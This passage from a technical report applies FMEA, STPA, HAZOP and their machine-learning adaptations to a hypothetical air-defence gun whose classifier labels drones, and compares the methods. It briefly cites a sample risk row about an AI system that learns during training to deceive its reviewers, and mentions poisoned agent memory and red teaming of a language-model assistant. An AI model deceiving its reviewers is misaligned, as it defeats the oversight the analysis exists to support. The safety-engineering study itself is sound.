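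Still, engineers can run a classifier on thousands of recorded images in an afternoon, which the hospital teams could not do with their patients. The engineers can therefore base the occurrence entry on measurements instead of opinion, provided the images match the conditions of use.

Errors also tend to cluster, so the error rate on most days differs from the average. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions on which driverless test cars in California left autonomous mode. Once adjusted for mileage and trend, the monthly counts had about twice the variance expected of independent events for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, but close to the expected variance for Cruise and Zoox. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because a car may leave autonomous mode for many reasons and a change of routes could also cause the variation.

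The remaining objection is that a system can cause harm when no component has failed. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, describe a lane-keeping system that accurately measures the distance to a lane marking. The marking is an old one that road workers have replaced, so the car drifts into the next lane. In another example, an uncrewed aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which is often a good choice. When it meets another aircraft head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, but it banks left into the other aircraft's path.

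Smith and colleagues sort hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether developers expected that kind of behaviour. They suggest preventing the expected kinds during development and relying more on detection and recovery in service for the unexpected ones. They intend the scheme to be used alongside FMEA.

How much of this an FMEA misses depends on how the team defines failure in the first step. In the example of friendly drones that look exactly like the enemy's, a classifier whose task is to recognise drones is right to label one of them a drone, so the FMEA will have no row for the error. If its task is to recognise hostile drones, the same label is a failure and gets a row. A broad definition therefore catches some of these cases, but it does not catch hazards that arise between components, such as when an operator stops checking labels because they are nearly always right.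 The Ministry of Defence lists human and external influences and combinations of failures among the things FMEA handles badly.

Salay and colleagues were right that a learned component needs no new theory of failure. Their paper also contains much of the case against stopping at that conclusion, including the warning that a training set may under-represent the safety-critical cases. The objections show that one row per component is too coarse. The team needs a row for each combination of error and condition that calls for a different safeguard.

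### AI-FMEA and other adaptations

The most developed recent proposal is the AI-FMEA that Pan and colleagues published in September 2026. It sorts failures into four levels, which would apply to the gun as follows:

| Level | What fails | Possible case at the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | A prediction, the data supply or the supporting software | The classifier labels a helicopter "drone" |
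| 2. Operational loop | The checks and stopping rules around the model | The gun keeps firing on an old label after the radar has switched to another object |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The limits on what the system may do | The gun engages outside the sector that the commander assigned |
| 4. Network and governance | Connections between systems, or their oversight | Two guns share one wrong label, and each treats the other's as confirmation |

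An incident may involve several levels. Pan and colleagues also group causes by origin. Data problems include missing records, wrong labels and drift. Model problems include brittleness (a small change in the input changes the output), shortcut learning (reliance on an irrelevant clue) and scores that overstate how likely the model is to be right. Tools can time out or change their format. People may trust the automation too much, lack a clear route for raising an alarm or fail to control changes.

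Their summary worksheet lists 12 failure modes, with typical causes, detection signals and controls for each. Many, such as poisoned memory and invented facts, concern AI agents built on language models. Drift, brittleness, overconfidence and tool failure are the most relevant to an image classifier. The worksheet has no columns for severity or occurrence, so a military team would have to add both before ranking the failure modes.

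For now, AI-FMEA is best used as a list of prompts for the analyst, because there is no evidence yet that it finds more hazards than an ordinary FMEA. The three case studies in Pan and colleagues' perspective paper (the California cars, a classifier under attack and a simulation of perception errors) illustrate statistical models of reliability. None of them compares teams that used the worksheet with teams that did not. Pan and colleagues describe their main recommendations for AI agents as sound engineering practice without "quantified effects on field reliability".

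Another adaptation analyses how engineers make the component instead of the finished component. According to the reference list in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), a 2025 SAE paper, "Introducing the ML FMEA", applies process FMEA to machine-learning development. Process FMEA examines how each production step can fail. For the gun, one step would be labelling the images, and one failure mode would be a tired labeller marking distant helicopters as drones. This method suits learned components well because many of their faults arise before the software runs. The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 similarly includes a safety analysis of the data set, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes alongside FMEA of the model.

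Military examples are fewer. Cruz and colleagues, a student team, divided an air and missile defence engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the kill, and listed safety concerns for each. One of their three scenarios starts with operators who do not trust the software, a cause that an analysis limited to broken parts would leave out.

It is hard to fill new rows of the analysis table with useful entries, even though the rows themselves are easy to add. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample row in which an AI system has learned during training to deceive its reviewers. The row lists the severity as "Catastrophic" and the occurrence as "Low but non-zero". These ratings may justify further study, but an engineer could not use them to choose between two safeguards.

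### Three rows for the gun's classifier

Suppose the classifier gives each label a score from 0 to 1, and the gun fires automatically only if the label is "drone" and the score is above 0.95. Otherwise, the operator decides whether to fire. Three rows of the worksheet might then look like those below. The worst effect in each is a shot at a crewed aircraft, so the severity is Catastrophic.

| Failure mode | Causes | Signals | Controls |
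|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a rare type of friendly helicopter "drone" | Few training images of the type, all taken from the side | High error rate for that type in tests; a type on the flight schedule that is absent from the training set | Collect more images; block fire at large or fast tracks; hold automatic fire when the type is due |
| Labels a friendly aircraft "drone" in dust | Dust in the air or on the lens; no dusty training images | Low contrast; labels that change from one frame to the next; radar and camera disagree about size | Clean the lens; add dusty images; switch off automatic fire when contrast is low |
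| Gives a wrong label a score above 0.95 | Training that rewards high scores; unfamiliar objects; retraining without a new check of the scores | Wrong labels with high scores; a gap between scores and measured accuracy | Adjust the scores against test results in each condition; require a second source of information |

The first row shows why the team should list aircraft types by name. A type that makes up 1 in 200 friendly tracks would appear about 10 times in a test of 2,000. Even if the classifier got all 10 wrong, its overall error rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

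The failure in the second row can occur even when neither the camera nor the classifier is broken. An FMEA of the camera, like the one for driverless cars in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), could identify further causes. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that detects failures of an AI component and moves a vehicle to a safe state. The control for the gun needs care because the gun has no equally simple option, since holding fire may let a hostile drone through.

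The overstated score in the third row disables a safeguard against the failures in the first two. It is easy to underrate because it does no damage if the label is right. The team may be counting on low scores to send doubtful images to the operator, but a classifier that gives 0.99 to a blurred helicopter will not refer the image. An analyst who assumes that only one thing fails at a time could miss this. MIL-STD-1629A partly addresses the problem by requiring the analyst to also consider what happens when a second failure follows an undetectable one. Overconfidence is often undetectable, since an operator who sees a score of 0.99 cannot tell that it should have been 0.6.

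### The same row with occurrence by condition

The dust row still needs an occurrence entry. Suppose the team tests the classifier on recordings of 60,000 friendly tracks from several bases and finds 30 wrong labels. The average error rate is again 1 in 2,000, or about seven wrong labels a year.

The team then sorts the recordings by visibility. Dust affected 2,400 of the tracks, or 4%, and the classifier mislabelled 24 of them. It mislabelled only 6 of the other 57,600. If 4% of the tracks at the gun's base are also dusty, the single entry becomes two:

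| Condition | Friendly tracks a year | Error rate | Wrong labels a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions (average) | 14,600 | 1 in 2,000 | 7.3 |
| Clear air | 14,016 | 1 in 9,600 | About 1.5 |
| Dust | 584 | 1 in 100 | About 5.8 |

The team should expect one wrong label every 50 days on average, but the rate depends heavily on dust. It should expect 40 ÷ 9,600 wrong labels on a clear day, or about one every 240 days, and 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4 on a day of continuous dust, or two every five days.

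The split also changes the choice of control. A team that saw only the average would naturally ask for a more accurate classifier. The two rows let the team see that switching off automatic fire in dust would stop about 80% of the wrong labels from leading to automatic fire, while affecting only 4% of friendly tracks. The drawback could be larger than 4% suggests, because an enemy who learned of the rule could attack in dust.

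Dust also makes a wrong label harder to detect. In clear air, an operator looking at the camera picture can probably recognise a helicopter. In dust, the operator has to judge from the same poor picture the classifier uses, so human approval is least reliable where the classifier makes most of its errors. An analyst who estimated β, the chance that a wrong label ends in a shot, from clear-weather trials would set it too low for the dust row.

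Condition-specific rows are also easier to reuse. For a new base, the team can enter that base's share of dusty tracks and recalculate, as with the base where half of the friendly aircraft return at dusk. This assumes that dust at the new base looks like dust in the recordings, which the team would have to check.

The approach depends on knowing which conditions to separate. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) identifies the difficulty in applying FMEA to a driverless vehicle as finding a complete, or at least representative, set of scenes in which to investigate the effects. The team also cannot split the data indefinitely. There might be only three tracks of a rare helicopter in dust at dusk, and even if all three were labeled correctly, they would be too few to estimate the error rate. The recordings still contain no snow, so the entry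 for snow should be "unknown" rather than 1 in 2,000.

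## STPA of a system with a machine-learning component

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from losses and identifies the commands that could cause them, whether or not anything has failed. An FMEA starts from failures, so it usually has no row for a mishap in which every part worked as specified. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed STPA, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry it out.

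### Accidents as a problem of control

FMEA and similar methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which one failure leads to the next. Engineers can break the chain with more reliable parts, spares or barriers. STPA is based on a different model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which people and software keep a system safe by controlling it, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate. A broken part can make control inadequate, but so can a missing requirement, a late report or two controllers that each leave an action to the other.

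Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy incident in which the pilot followed instructions and the software worked as designed. Some aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

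A controller in STAMP has a control algorithm, which chooses commands, and a process model, which represents the current state of whatever it controls. Feedback updates the process model. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong, as when a brake controller's process model still shows the aircraft in the air after it has landed. In the gun, a fire-control computer decides whether to fire, and the classifier's label is one of the inputs to the computer's process model.

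### Losses and hazards

The analysis begins with a list of losses, which can include anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the gun, the list might be:

- L-1: death or injury of friendly forces or civilians
- L-2: damage to friendly or civilian aircraft or other property
- L-3: failure to protect the base from drones

Because L-3 is on the list, the team has to analyse missed drones whether or not an enemy attack counts as a mishap. The team should still mark which losses are mishaps under MIL-STD-882E, because the standard's rules on accepting risk apply to those losses.

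A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Each hazard refers to the losses it could cause:

- H-1: The gun fires at something other than a hostile drone [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: Shells enter a space that people or friendly aircraft occupy [L-1, L-2].
- H-3: The gun does not engage a hostile drone within range [L-1, L-2, L-3].

As in MIL-STD-882E, "the classifier makes an error" is a cause and does not belong on this list. Listing it as a hazard would focus the team on the classifier before anyone had considered other causes. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. The team then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "the gun must fire only at hostile drones".

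### The control structure

Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. Controllers with more authority go higher on the page, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The commander is at the top of the gun's diagram, followed by the operator, the fire-control computer and the gun. The corridor guard appears beside the computer and can also act on the gun. A separate column shows the engineering team, whose decisions affect the gun through the installed version of the classifier.

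| Controller | Commands | Acts on | Feedback and other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Set the sector, the mode (automatic or with approval) and the definition of a hostile drone | Operator, fire-control computer | Engagement reports, flight schedule |
| Operator | Approve fire, hold fire | Fire-control computer | Radar tracks, camera picture, label and score |
| Fire-control computer | Fire | Gun | Radar tracks, camera picture, label and score, state of the gun |
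| Corridor guard | Block fire | Gun | Position of the target, corridor map |
| Airspace office | Change the corridor map | Corridor guard | Flight plans |
| Engineering team | Choose training images, retrain, set the score needed for automatic fire, release a version | Classifier | Test results, error reports from the base |

The table already shows two weaknesses. The airspace office gets no feedback from the guard, so it cannot tell whether the guard has loaded a new map. The engineering team learns of errors in service only if someone at the base recognises and reports them.

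### Unsafe control actions

The team now asks when each command would lead to a hazard. It considers four cases: the controller does not give the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table below covers "fire", which comes from the computer, and "hold fire", which comes from the operator and stays in force until the operator releases it.

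| Type | "Fire" (fire-control computer) | "Hold fire" (operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not give the command | F1: while a hostile drone is in range and the line of fire is clear [H-3] | O1: while the gun is about to fire at a friendly helicopter [H-1] |
| Gives the command | F2: while the target is a friendly or civilian aircraft [H-1]; F3: while a friendly aircraft is behind the target [H-2] | O2: while a hostile drone is approaching and the line of fire is clear [H-3] |
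| Gives it at the wrong time | F4: too late, when the hostile drone is already over the barracks [H-2] | O3: too late, when shells are already flying towards a friendly helicopter [H-1] |
| Stops too soon or continues too long | F5: stops before the hostile drone is disabled [H-3]; F6: continues after the drone has fallen and a helicopter has entered the line of fire [H-2] | O4: releases the hold while a friendly helicopter is still the target [H-1]; O5: keeps the hold on after the helicopter has left and a hostile drone is approaching [H-3] |

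Every entry has to state the real situation that makes the command unsafe, not what the controller takes it to be. Writing F2 as "gives 'fire' when it wrongly classifies a helicopter as a drone" would assume the cause, and the team could then overlook a case in which the classifier correctly labels a drone but the gun aims at a helicopter beside it.

The team also keeps F2 in the table even though the guard is meant to prevent it, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and a safeguard may fail when it is needed. For the same reason, STPA gives no probabilities. To place a hazard in the standard's risk matrix, the team still needs figures from the FMEA, such as the classifier's error rate in dust.

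### Two loss scenarios

In the last step, the team explains how each unsafe control action could happen. It also looks for cases where a controller gives a safe command but the system doesn't carry it out properly, such as when a congested network delivers a "hold fire" command three seconds late.

In one scenario for F3, no component fails. The gun is in automatic mode, and a hostile drone is approaching at a range of 1,000 metres. The classifier correctly labels it a drone with a score of 0.99. A friendly helicopter is flying inside its own corridor, 600 metres behind the drone, and the radar is correctly tracking both. The guard checks the target's position, finds that it is outside every corridor and allows the shot. The gun fires with its specified accuracy. Some shells miss the drone, and one hits the helicopter about two seconds after leaving the barrel.

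The computer gave the command because its control algorithm uses only the target's track, so a more accurate classifier would make no difference. The team had written the corridor rule to stop the gun from targeting friendly aircraft, but had written no rule about aircraft behind the target. The radar already supplied the necessary information, so the fix is a new constraint that the computer must not fire while any other track is in the space the shells can reach. Shells that self-destruct just beyond the target would also help.

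In a scenario for F2, the classifier does make an error. Dust is blowing across the approach to the base, and a helicopter pilot leaves the corridor to fly around the thickest part. The camera image has low contrast, and the classifier labels the helicopter a drone with a score of 0.97. The computer's process model now contains a hostile drone. Because the score is above 0.95, the computer fires without asking the operator. The guard does not block the shot because the helicopter is outside the corridor. The operator could still hold fire, but has only a few seconds and sees a blurred shape labeled as a drone with high confidence.

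The dust weakened all three protections at once. It blurred the picture for the classifier, led the pilot out of the area the guard covers and made it harder for the operator to notice the error. An analyst who treated these as independent failures and multiplied their probabilities could badly underestimate the risk. An FMEA that takes one failure at a time would include a row for the dust but could easily miss its connection with the corridor.

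### Where standard STPA stops

The dust scenario explains why the gun fired, but not why the classifier labelled a helicopter as a drone. With conventional software, an analyst can usually find the reason for such an error. In an aircraft example from Leveson and Thomas, a brake controller does not brake after landing because its process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has stopped. This happens when the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid function is working. An engineer who knows this can change how the controller uses the signal.

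The handbook has a category for the classifier's error, in which a controller receives correct feedback but interprets it incorrectly. The camera accurately showed a helicopter in dust, and the classifier mislabeled it. But the interpretation depends on millions of parameters, and standard STPA has no procedure for working out why a trained network gave the picture that label.

STPA is harder to apply when the learned component chooses the commands itself. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, consider drones trained by reinforcement learning, where a network turns sensor readings directly into movements. STPA requires an analyst to identify individual control actions and their contexts, but such a network has no separate navigation or obstacle-avoidance module to examine. Analysing every combination of state and action quickly becomes unmanageable. The gun is easier to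 analyse because its classifier only supplies a label and conventional software decides what to do with it, which is a good reason to keep the learned part of a weapon small.

The table of unsafe control actions is also limited to the situations that the analyst thinks of. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, but this does not extend to the situations listed under each type. F2 includes civilian aircraft only because the team had already thought of paragliders in the FHA.

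### DeepSTPA: adding development and the layers of the network

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how others had used STPA on systems with learned components. The review started with 144 papers and kept 31 that properly combined STPA with machine learning. Road vehicles were the most common application, and others included ships, drones, industrial robots and a smart television. By the review's classification, 29 of the 31 papers modelled only the system in operation, two also modelled its development, and none looked inside the learned component.

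Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds both. It represents data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment as linked stages with their own commands and feedback, and it divides the network into layers. Qi and colleagues demonstrated it on an emergency brake for cars whose controller learns by reinforcement learning, and compared the result with an earlier STPA of emergency braking. They reported five unsafe control actions:

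| Level | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Development | A developer designs an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training |
| Development | A developer chooses the wrong training settings |
| Operation | The component does not give the correct braking signal |
| Inside the network | A layer scans the image too coarsely and loses information |
| Inside the network | The network's estimate of the value of an action differs from the true value |

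Standard STPA would find the missing braking signal but, according to Qi and colleagues, could not find the developer's errors without a model of development. Adding the developers to the analysis is useful because someone can review a reward function before training starts. For the gun, the same approach identifies the engineering team's decision to release the classifier because its average error rate was 1 in 2,000, although the rate in dust was 1 in 100. The unsafe control action is "releases a version for automatic fire while its error rate in a known condition is above the limit", and a programme manager can prevent it by requiring results for each condition.

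The entries inside the network are less convincing. The case study does not show that coarse scanning ever caused a car to miss an obstacle. Qi and colleagues list causes for the error in estimated value, such as poor generalisation and rewards that come too rarely, and remedies such as more varied training data. Most of these would apply to almost any system trained by reinforcement learning. The entries also lack a context, such as a wet road or a pedestrian at night, so a test engineer cannot tell from them which situations to try.

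Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA's coverage of hazards and causes as comprehensive and STPA's as partial, but they also rated DeepSTPA higher in cost and complexity. They developed DeepSTPA themselves and had no independent record of the brake's actual hazards to check their ratings against. The missing development stage is more a gap in how people had applied STPA than in the method itself, since Leveson and Thomas show a control structure that covers both development and operation, including regulators and company management.

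Another adaptation, *From Silos to Systems* (2024), gives guidelines called PHASE for applying the four steps to machine-learning systems, and extends the list of losses to harms other than death and physical damage. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), practitioners seldom try to anticipate the hazards of machine-learning products, although FMEA and STPA offer systematic ways to identify risks early.

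### HAZOP and its layered version, HILLS

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry, where Lawley described it in 1974. A team of experts divides a process into nodes and combines guide words with each node's attributes to think of deviations. For a pipe, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", and "more" and "pressure" give "more pressure". The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, and for ways to prevent it or limit the harm. For the gun's label, the same method would give "no label" and "late label".

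HAZOP assumes that problems arise when a system deviates from what its designers intended, so a team using it could easily miss the helicopter behind the drone. The guide word "as well as" might help if it made someone ask what the shells could hit as well as the target.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted HAZOP to machine learning, with support from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their version, HILLS, has separate levels for the whole system, the development of the learned component and that component's internal structure. They added the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that people cannot label). They also gave some existing guide words new meanings, so that "less" can refer to too little data.

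A case study applied HILLS to an underwater vehicle that finds a dock with a camera and an object detector. At the system level, the deviation "no action" could send the vehicle on an erratic path, for instance because the camera had stopped sending data. One countermeasure was to add an acoustic guidance system as a second source of information. At the development level, "wrong label" led to low prediction accuracy, and one countermeasure was to check the labels. Inside the network, "wrong extracting" of image features led to wrong outputs, and unsuitable settings were one of the causes.

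The development level is the most useful addition for the gun. Considering "wrong label" would lead the team to ask about tired labellers, as it would in a process FMEA, but "incapable label" would also lead it to ask whether people had to choose a label for pictures too dusty to judge. Qi and colleagues assume that countermeasures are easier at higher levels, and suggest that a team may stop before the internal level if it has already dealt with all the hazards. For example, if the gun's computer switches off automatic fire in dust, the team may not need to know which layer of the classifier the dust affects.

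Connecting the levels is harder. Qi and colleagues suggest that the same guide word at two levels may point to a causal link, so that "no localisation" might explain "no action". They acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same cause, in which case the method would miss the link. They also sketch a network of conditional probabilities, but give only illustrative numbers and leave open how to apply it in practice.

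### Finding the conditions by experiment

Senczyszyn and colleagues take a different approach, called RL-STPA, in work the US Army funded under a contract on armaments systems. Because an analyst cannot determine why the network produces a given action, they look for the conditions in which it behaves unsafely. They divide a mission into phases, test each phase under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays, and use the failures to set operating limits or change the training.

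They trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million steps and examined its obstacle avoidance. The four types of unsafe control action were failing to avoid an obstacle, making an avoidance manoeuvre when there was none, reacting too late and not reacting strongly enough. They then increased the wind:

| Wind speed | Successful flights past a single obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 metres a second | 100% |
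| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with no wind and three trees instead of one. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded from the flight paths that most failures came from manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. Engineers can use this finding to decide where to stop using the drone and what to add to its training, although it does not explain what the network learned.

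The conclusion that the drone was safe in winds up to 4.5 metres a second is too generous. The plotted cases have 20 flights each. If the unplotted cases do too, one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed. Even 20 successes out of 20 are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%. In calm air, the drone completed every flight but came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres required by one of the analysis's own safety constraints. Senczyszyn and colleagues proposed more training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results to later work.

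They are right to warn more generally that the method can miss rare cases and that it depends on how well the simulation represents reality. Engineers could apply the same approach to the gun by adding artificial dust to recorded pictures in increasing amounts and noting when the system starts to mistake helicopters for drones. They would then need some recordings of real dust to check whether the artificial dust has the same effect.

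### People and machines that share control

A standard table covers one controller's command at a time, but some commands are unsafe only in combination. For example, the gun's operator and computer might each leave a decision to the other. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) presents a framework for describing how controllers share tasks. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) builds on this work with an extension called STPA-Teaming.

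Kopeikin defines nine ways in which controllers collaborate and adds them to the control diagram. The analyst then looks for unsafe combinations of commands that involve gaps, overlaps, transfers or mismatches in authority. If the base had two guns, these might be:

- Gap: a drone crosses from one gun's sector to the other's, and for three seconds neither gun engages it.
- Overlap: both guns fire at the same drone, and a second drone gets through.
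- Transfer: the commander switches from automatic mode to operator approval during an attack, and the operator does not notice the change and waits for the gun to fire.
- Mismatch: the operator is responsible for preventing fire on friendly aircraft but has no "hold fire" button for the second gun.

The number of combinations grows quickly. If five controllers each have one command that they can give or withhold, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, even without considering timing. Kopeikin therefore uses an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

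In a case study of crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones, STPA-Teaming found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not. This is encouraging, but the method's developer carried out the new analysis, and a second analysis may find more whatever method is used. For a single gun with one operator, the team could write out the combinations by hand. STPA-Teaming becomes more useful when several guns share tracks or when authority changes during an engagement.

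### Language models in defence analysis

Analysts have also started to apply STPA to large language models, which produce text in response to instructions. David Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute presented the idea in a talk, *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024). Charnetzki and Pomales of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, drew on that talk for a case study in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (2025). They did the study for the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing and presented it at a workshop that the Army sponsored with the Systems Engineering Research Center, a university research centre for the Pentagon.

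The system in the study is a fictional assistant for intelligence analysts. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that it searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model to help it answer. The model does not control a weapon, so the harm comes through a person who acts on its answer. Charnetzki and Pomales traced this path from the question to the answer and the decision, and arrived at six critical hazard scenarios:

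| Hazard scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the mission | Main tests of the whole system or its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor output goes undetected | High | High | User tests; correctness and relevance of answers |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Red teaming, in which testers try to misuse the system |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User tests |
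| The user cannot correct poor output | Low | High | User tests of corrections and fallbacks |
| The user puts the system to unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Red teaming |
| A harmless request produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Red teaming |

The ratings apply only to the invented case. AI specialists judge the technical risk and users judge the effect on the mission, using a list of questions. For undetected poor output, for example, they ask whether the documents contradict each other and how users will recognise a bad answer.

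The six scenarios are good starting points for test planning. SERC's (2025) report on the workshop describes the method as a way to examine possible failures earlier and more systematically, before the military puts a system into service. But the scenarios are general enough to fit almost any language-model assistant, and a programme would have to add the context and causes of each failure so that engineers can test for it and fix it. For example, "Poor output goes undetected" might become "the analyst forwards a summary that omits a contradicting report, because the search returned only five passages and the screen did not show that there were more".

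Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, applied STPA to the use of language models in safety-critical work. They found risks in the tool's behavior and in how people interact with it, and recommended validating the output and training the engineers who use it. They also called for empirical research into whether these measures work, which STPA alone cannot show.

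In STPA-Sec, a version of the method for security, analysts also consider how an adversary could cause an unsafe control action. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) combines STPA-Sec with wargames. A wargame could help analysts study the gun, because a person playing the enemy might think of flying a drone in front of a helicopter, forcing the base to choose between holding fire and risking the helicopter's crew.

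### How an STPA goes wrong

If the control diagram omits the people who train the model, the analysis will not identify any unsafe control actions by them, and the team can assign safety requirements only to the operator, the computer and the guard. For the gun, nobody would be required to report wrong labels to the engineers or test a new version in dust. A reviewer can check for this omission by picking any setting that affects safety, such as the 0.95 score for automatic fire, and looking in the diagram for the person who chose it and the feedback that would make them change it.

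The same check works for the commander. If the diagram leaves out the commander, automatic mode looks like a fixed property of the gun. No one in the diagram would be responsible for enforcing a constraint such as "automatic fire must be off when helicopters are due", and nobody would ask whether the flight schedule reaches the person who sets the mode. A team may also include the commander but assume that everyone follows orders. Leveson and Thomas warn that a command arrow means only that someone can send the command, not that anyone will receive or obey it.

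A weak loss scenario often ends with "the model makes an error". Such a scenario fits any system with a learned component, and the only requirement it leads to is to make the model better. The dust scenario is more useful because it includes the condition, the score, the reason the guard did not act and the release decision that let the classifier into service. If the team does not know why an error happens, it should write down what it would test to find out, for example whether the errors disappear when engineers digitally remove dust from the pictures.

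Lists of single causes have a similar weakness. "Dust", "helicopter outside corridor" and "operator under time pressure" look manageable as separate items, and only a full scenario shows that dust can cause the other two. The handbook compares such lists to an FMEA limited to single failures.

The final problem is constraints that nobody can test. All 31 papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues produced safety requirements, but by the survey's classification only four also produced test cases. Teams can phrase requirements from STPA so that they are testable, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes. For example, a team can test the requirement "the gun must stop firing within half a second of a 'hold fire' command", but not "the operator must remain alert" as it stands.

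A constraint with a number in it can still be impractical to test. Suppose the team requires that, in dust, the classifier label no more than 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft "drone" with a score above 0.95. To support this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 dusty tracks without such an error. The base has 584 dusty tracks a year, so collecting them there would take more than five years. The recordings from several bases contain 2,400 dusty tracks, which is also too few.

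Engineers could much more easily test a constraint on the conventional software, such as "the fire-control computer must not fire automatically when the picture's contrast is below a set limit". They could check the rule on recorded pictures in an afternoon. They would also have to check that the limit is set correctly, starting with the 24 dusty tracks that the classifier mislabelled. If six of those had contrast above the limit, the rule would miss a quarter of the known errors in dust.

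## Choosing among the methods: what comparisons of them have found

Doing all these analyses in full would take the gun's team a lot of expert time, so the team needs to know what it would lose by leaving one out. Several researchers have studied this by applying two methods to the same system or by giving several analysts the same method.

For machine learning, there is more evidence about what practitioners think of the methods than about how well the methods work. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, only two of whom were engineers. In interviews of about an hour, the participants described their current practice and gave their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could give such work a suitable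 structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. But an earlier study of eight people by Martelaro and colleagues, which they cite, concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems. Rismani's participants did not analyse a system with either method, so the interviews cannot show which one finds more hazards.

### Two methods on one system

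Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react. One analyst used STPA and another used FMEA. They worked from the same documents, and the FMEA analyst did not see the STPA results.

STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, but the two lists were quite different. The paper's mapping merges them into 30 distinct hazards:

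| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

The paper's text gives nine for "STPA only", but the mapping and the percentages both fit 11. The hazards that only STPA found included unnecessary automatic braking. One that only FMEA found was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for missing and delayed signals.

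The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations by comparing two searches, and the same calculation works for hazards. STPA found 22 of the 30 and FMEA found 19, with 11 in common, so the estimated total is 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38, which would leave about eight hazards on neither list. The estimate assumes that the searches were independent and that all hazards were equally easy to find. The true number could well be higher, because both analysts would tend to miss hazards that could not be inferred from the documents they shared.

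With one analyst per method, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the methods rather than the people. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) used 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The third method was fault tree analysis, in which analysts start with a mishap and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

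| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reported safety requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of real items that a search finds. They had no independent list of the requirements each system needed, so they divided each method's requirements by the total from all three methods. The three averages add up to 1, so either no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the total counts duplicates. Either way, the figure measures how many requirements a method produced, and a group could raise its score by writing down trivial ones.

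The second row is more informative, but the list of types came partly from a book by Leveson, and this may have favoured her method, STPA. Each method also had only three group reports. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write more with STPA, but it does not show whether they find the hazards that matter most.

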